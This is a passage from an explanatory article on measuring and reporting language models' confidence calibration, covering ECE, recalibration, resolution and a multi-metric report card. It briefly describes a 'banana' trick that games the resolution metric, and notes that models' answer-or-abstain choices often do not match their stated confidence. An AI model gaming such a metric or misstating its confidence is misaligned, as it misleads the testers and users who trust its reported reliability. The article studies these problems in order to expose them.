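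The opposing view is that testers should judge a model's confidence scores uncorrected, because most users take them at face value. A company that processes thousands of similar documents can grade a sample and correct the scores, but someone who asks a chatbot a single medical question has no such sample and may see "95%" when answers with that score are right 85% of the time. Yona and colleagues, who put discrimination first when judging ways to reduce hallucinations, also want a model's wording to match its internal confidence. They argue that users can trust a model that makes mistakes if it expresses its uncertainty accurately, though they didn't test this on users.

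A correction can also stop working when the questions change. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling only partly reduced the overconfidence of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on unfamiliar data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested two versions of a calibration method. One worked well on familiar data but did worse than raw token probabilities when moved from one set of mathematics problems to another. The other still helped after a change of language, cutting ECE from 0.14 to 0.08.

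The gated-automation study found that ranking held up better than thresholds on new questions. On six unfamiliar datasets, Gemma's accuracy fell to 65%, and the confidence head's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83. But answers that scored above 0.5 were right only 88% of the time, down from 95%. Even with a new threshold chosen in hindsight, the head could automate only 21% of answers at 95% accuracy, down from 62%.

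Suppose the newer model, after its correction, is tested on harder questions, and both groups' success rates drop by 15 points, to 70% and 45%. Its stated confidences are still 85% and 60%, so its ECE is 0.15, higher than the 0.12 it had before the correction. Without the correction, its ECE would now be 0.27. If the new questions are easier instead, with success rates of 95% and 80%, the original confidences would match those rates exactly, while the corrected ones give an ECE of 0.12. A correction fitted to one set of questions can therefore reduce ECE on another set without eliminating it, or it can increase it.

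Dey and colleagues propose a way to recalibrate confidence on new questions without grading any of the answers. They train a separate predictor of correctness on old, graded questions, run it on the new ones, and fit the relabelling to its predictions. The predictor can be wrong about individual answers as long as its errors cancel out at each confidence level. If it overestimates the chance that each new answer is correct, the relabelled confidence will also be too high.

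Even a successful correction does not remove the grouping loss described earlier. In another of their examples, a model has an ECE of zero, but all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours, so anyone who knew about the confusion could find the errors.

The dispute arises partly because users have different needs. Calibration error is a minor problem for a company with stable questions and graded answers, where discrimination matters more, but it misleads people who read the percentage in a chat window. A ranking that leaves out either term will mislead one of these groups, so testers should publish both separately.

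### A report card for each model

No single metric both reliably exposes a decline in confidence and resists gaming, so a tester needs several. A short report card could include accuracy, calibration error, resolution, the error rate at a stated coverage, and net scores under several penalties. Here is how it would look for the two models. Brackets give approximate 95% intervals for 1,000 independent questions, and net scores are in points per 100 questions.

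| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% (47 to 53) | 80% (78 to 82) |
| Calibration error | 0 (0 to 0.001) | 0.016 (0.009 to 0.023) |
| Resolution | 0.060 (0.047 to 0.073) | 0.010 (0.004 to 0.016) |
| Resolution as a share of its maximum | 24% | 6% |
| Errors at 40% coverage | 20% (16 to 24) | 15% (13 to 17) |
| Net score, error costs 1 | 24 (20 to 28) | 60 (55 to 65) |
| Net score, error costs 3 | 8 (2 to 14) | 20 (10 to 30) |
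| Net score, error costs 9 | 0 | −40 (−60 to −20) |

The first four rows show that accuracy rose while calibration and resolution got worse. The share of the maximum is resolution divided by the uncertainty term, which differs between the two models. The newer model has the lower net score only under the heaviest of the three penalties, so the split should matter to readers who would apply a penalty that heavy.

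The card would also show the effect of the "banana" trick, which raises the newer model's resolution from 0.010 to 0.116 but lowers its accuracy by 12 points. With a one-point penalty per error, the trick also lowers the net score from 60 to 56, even though the model withholds the "banana" answers because of their 0% confidence.

These net scores assume that each model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. Models often ignore stated penalties, so a tester should put each penalty in the prompt and score the model's responses. The tester could also report the scores calculated from stated confidence. A large gap between the two would show that the model's choices to answer or abstain don't match its stated confidence.

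The intervals widen quickly as the penalty grows, because a few errors can change the total a lot. With a penalty of 9, the newer model's interval spans 40 points even with 1,000 questions. To compare two models, the tester should repeatedly resample the questions, keeping both models' answers to each question together, and calculate the difference between their scores each time. That way, an unusually hard sample affects both models.

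A card could also include calibration error after correction. The tester would fit the correction on some subjects and measure the error on the others, to show how well it works on different questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that fitting and testing on the same answers makes ECE look too good. Anyone comparing calibration between models of very different accuracy could add the matched comparisons from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, with the cautions given earlier.

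Finally, each card has to list the method the tester used to obtain the confidence, because the choice of method can matter as much as the model. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* tried three methods with one Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 short factual questions. The AUROC was 0.56 for stated percentages, 0.60 for P(True) and 0.83 for agreement among 16 samples.

AUROC can also depend on when the model is asked for its confidence. *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its confidence on mathematics problems both before and after it solved them. The AUROC was 0.50 before and 0.79 after. A tester who asked only beforehand would conclude that the model's confidence didn't help separate the problems it got right from those it got wrong, even though its confidence afterwards was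 quite useful for this.
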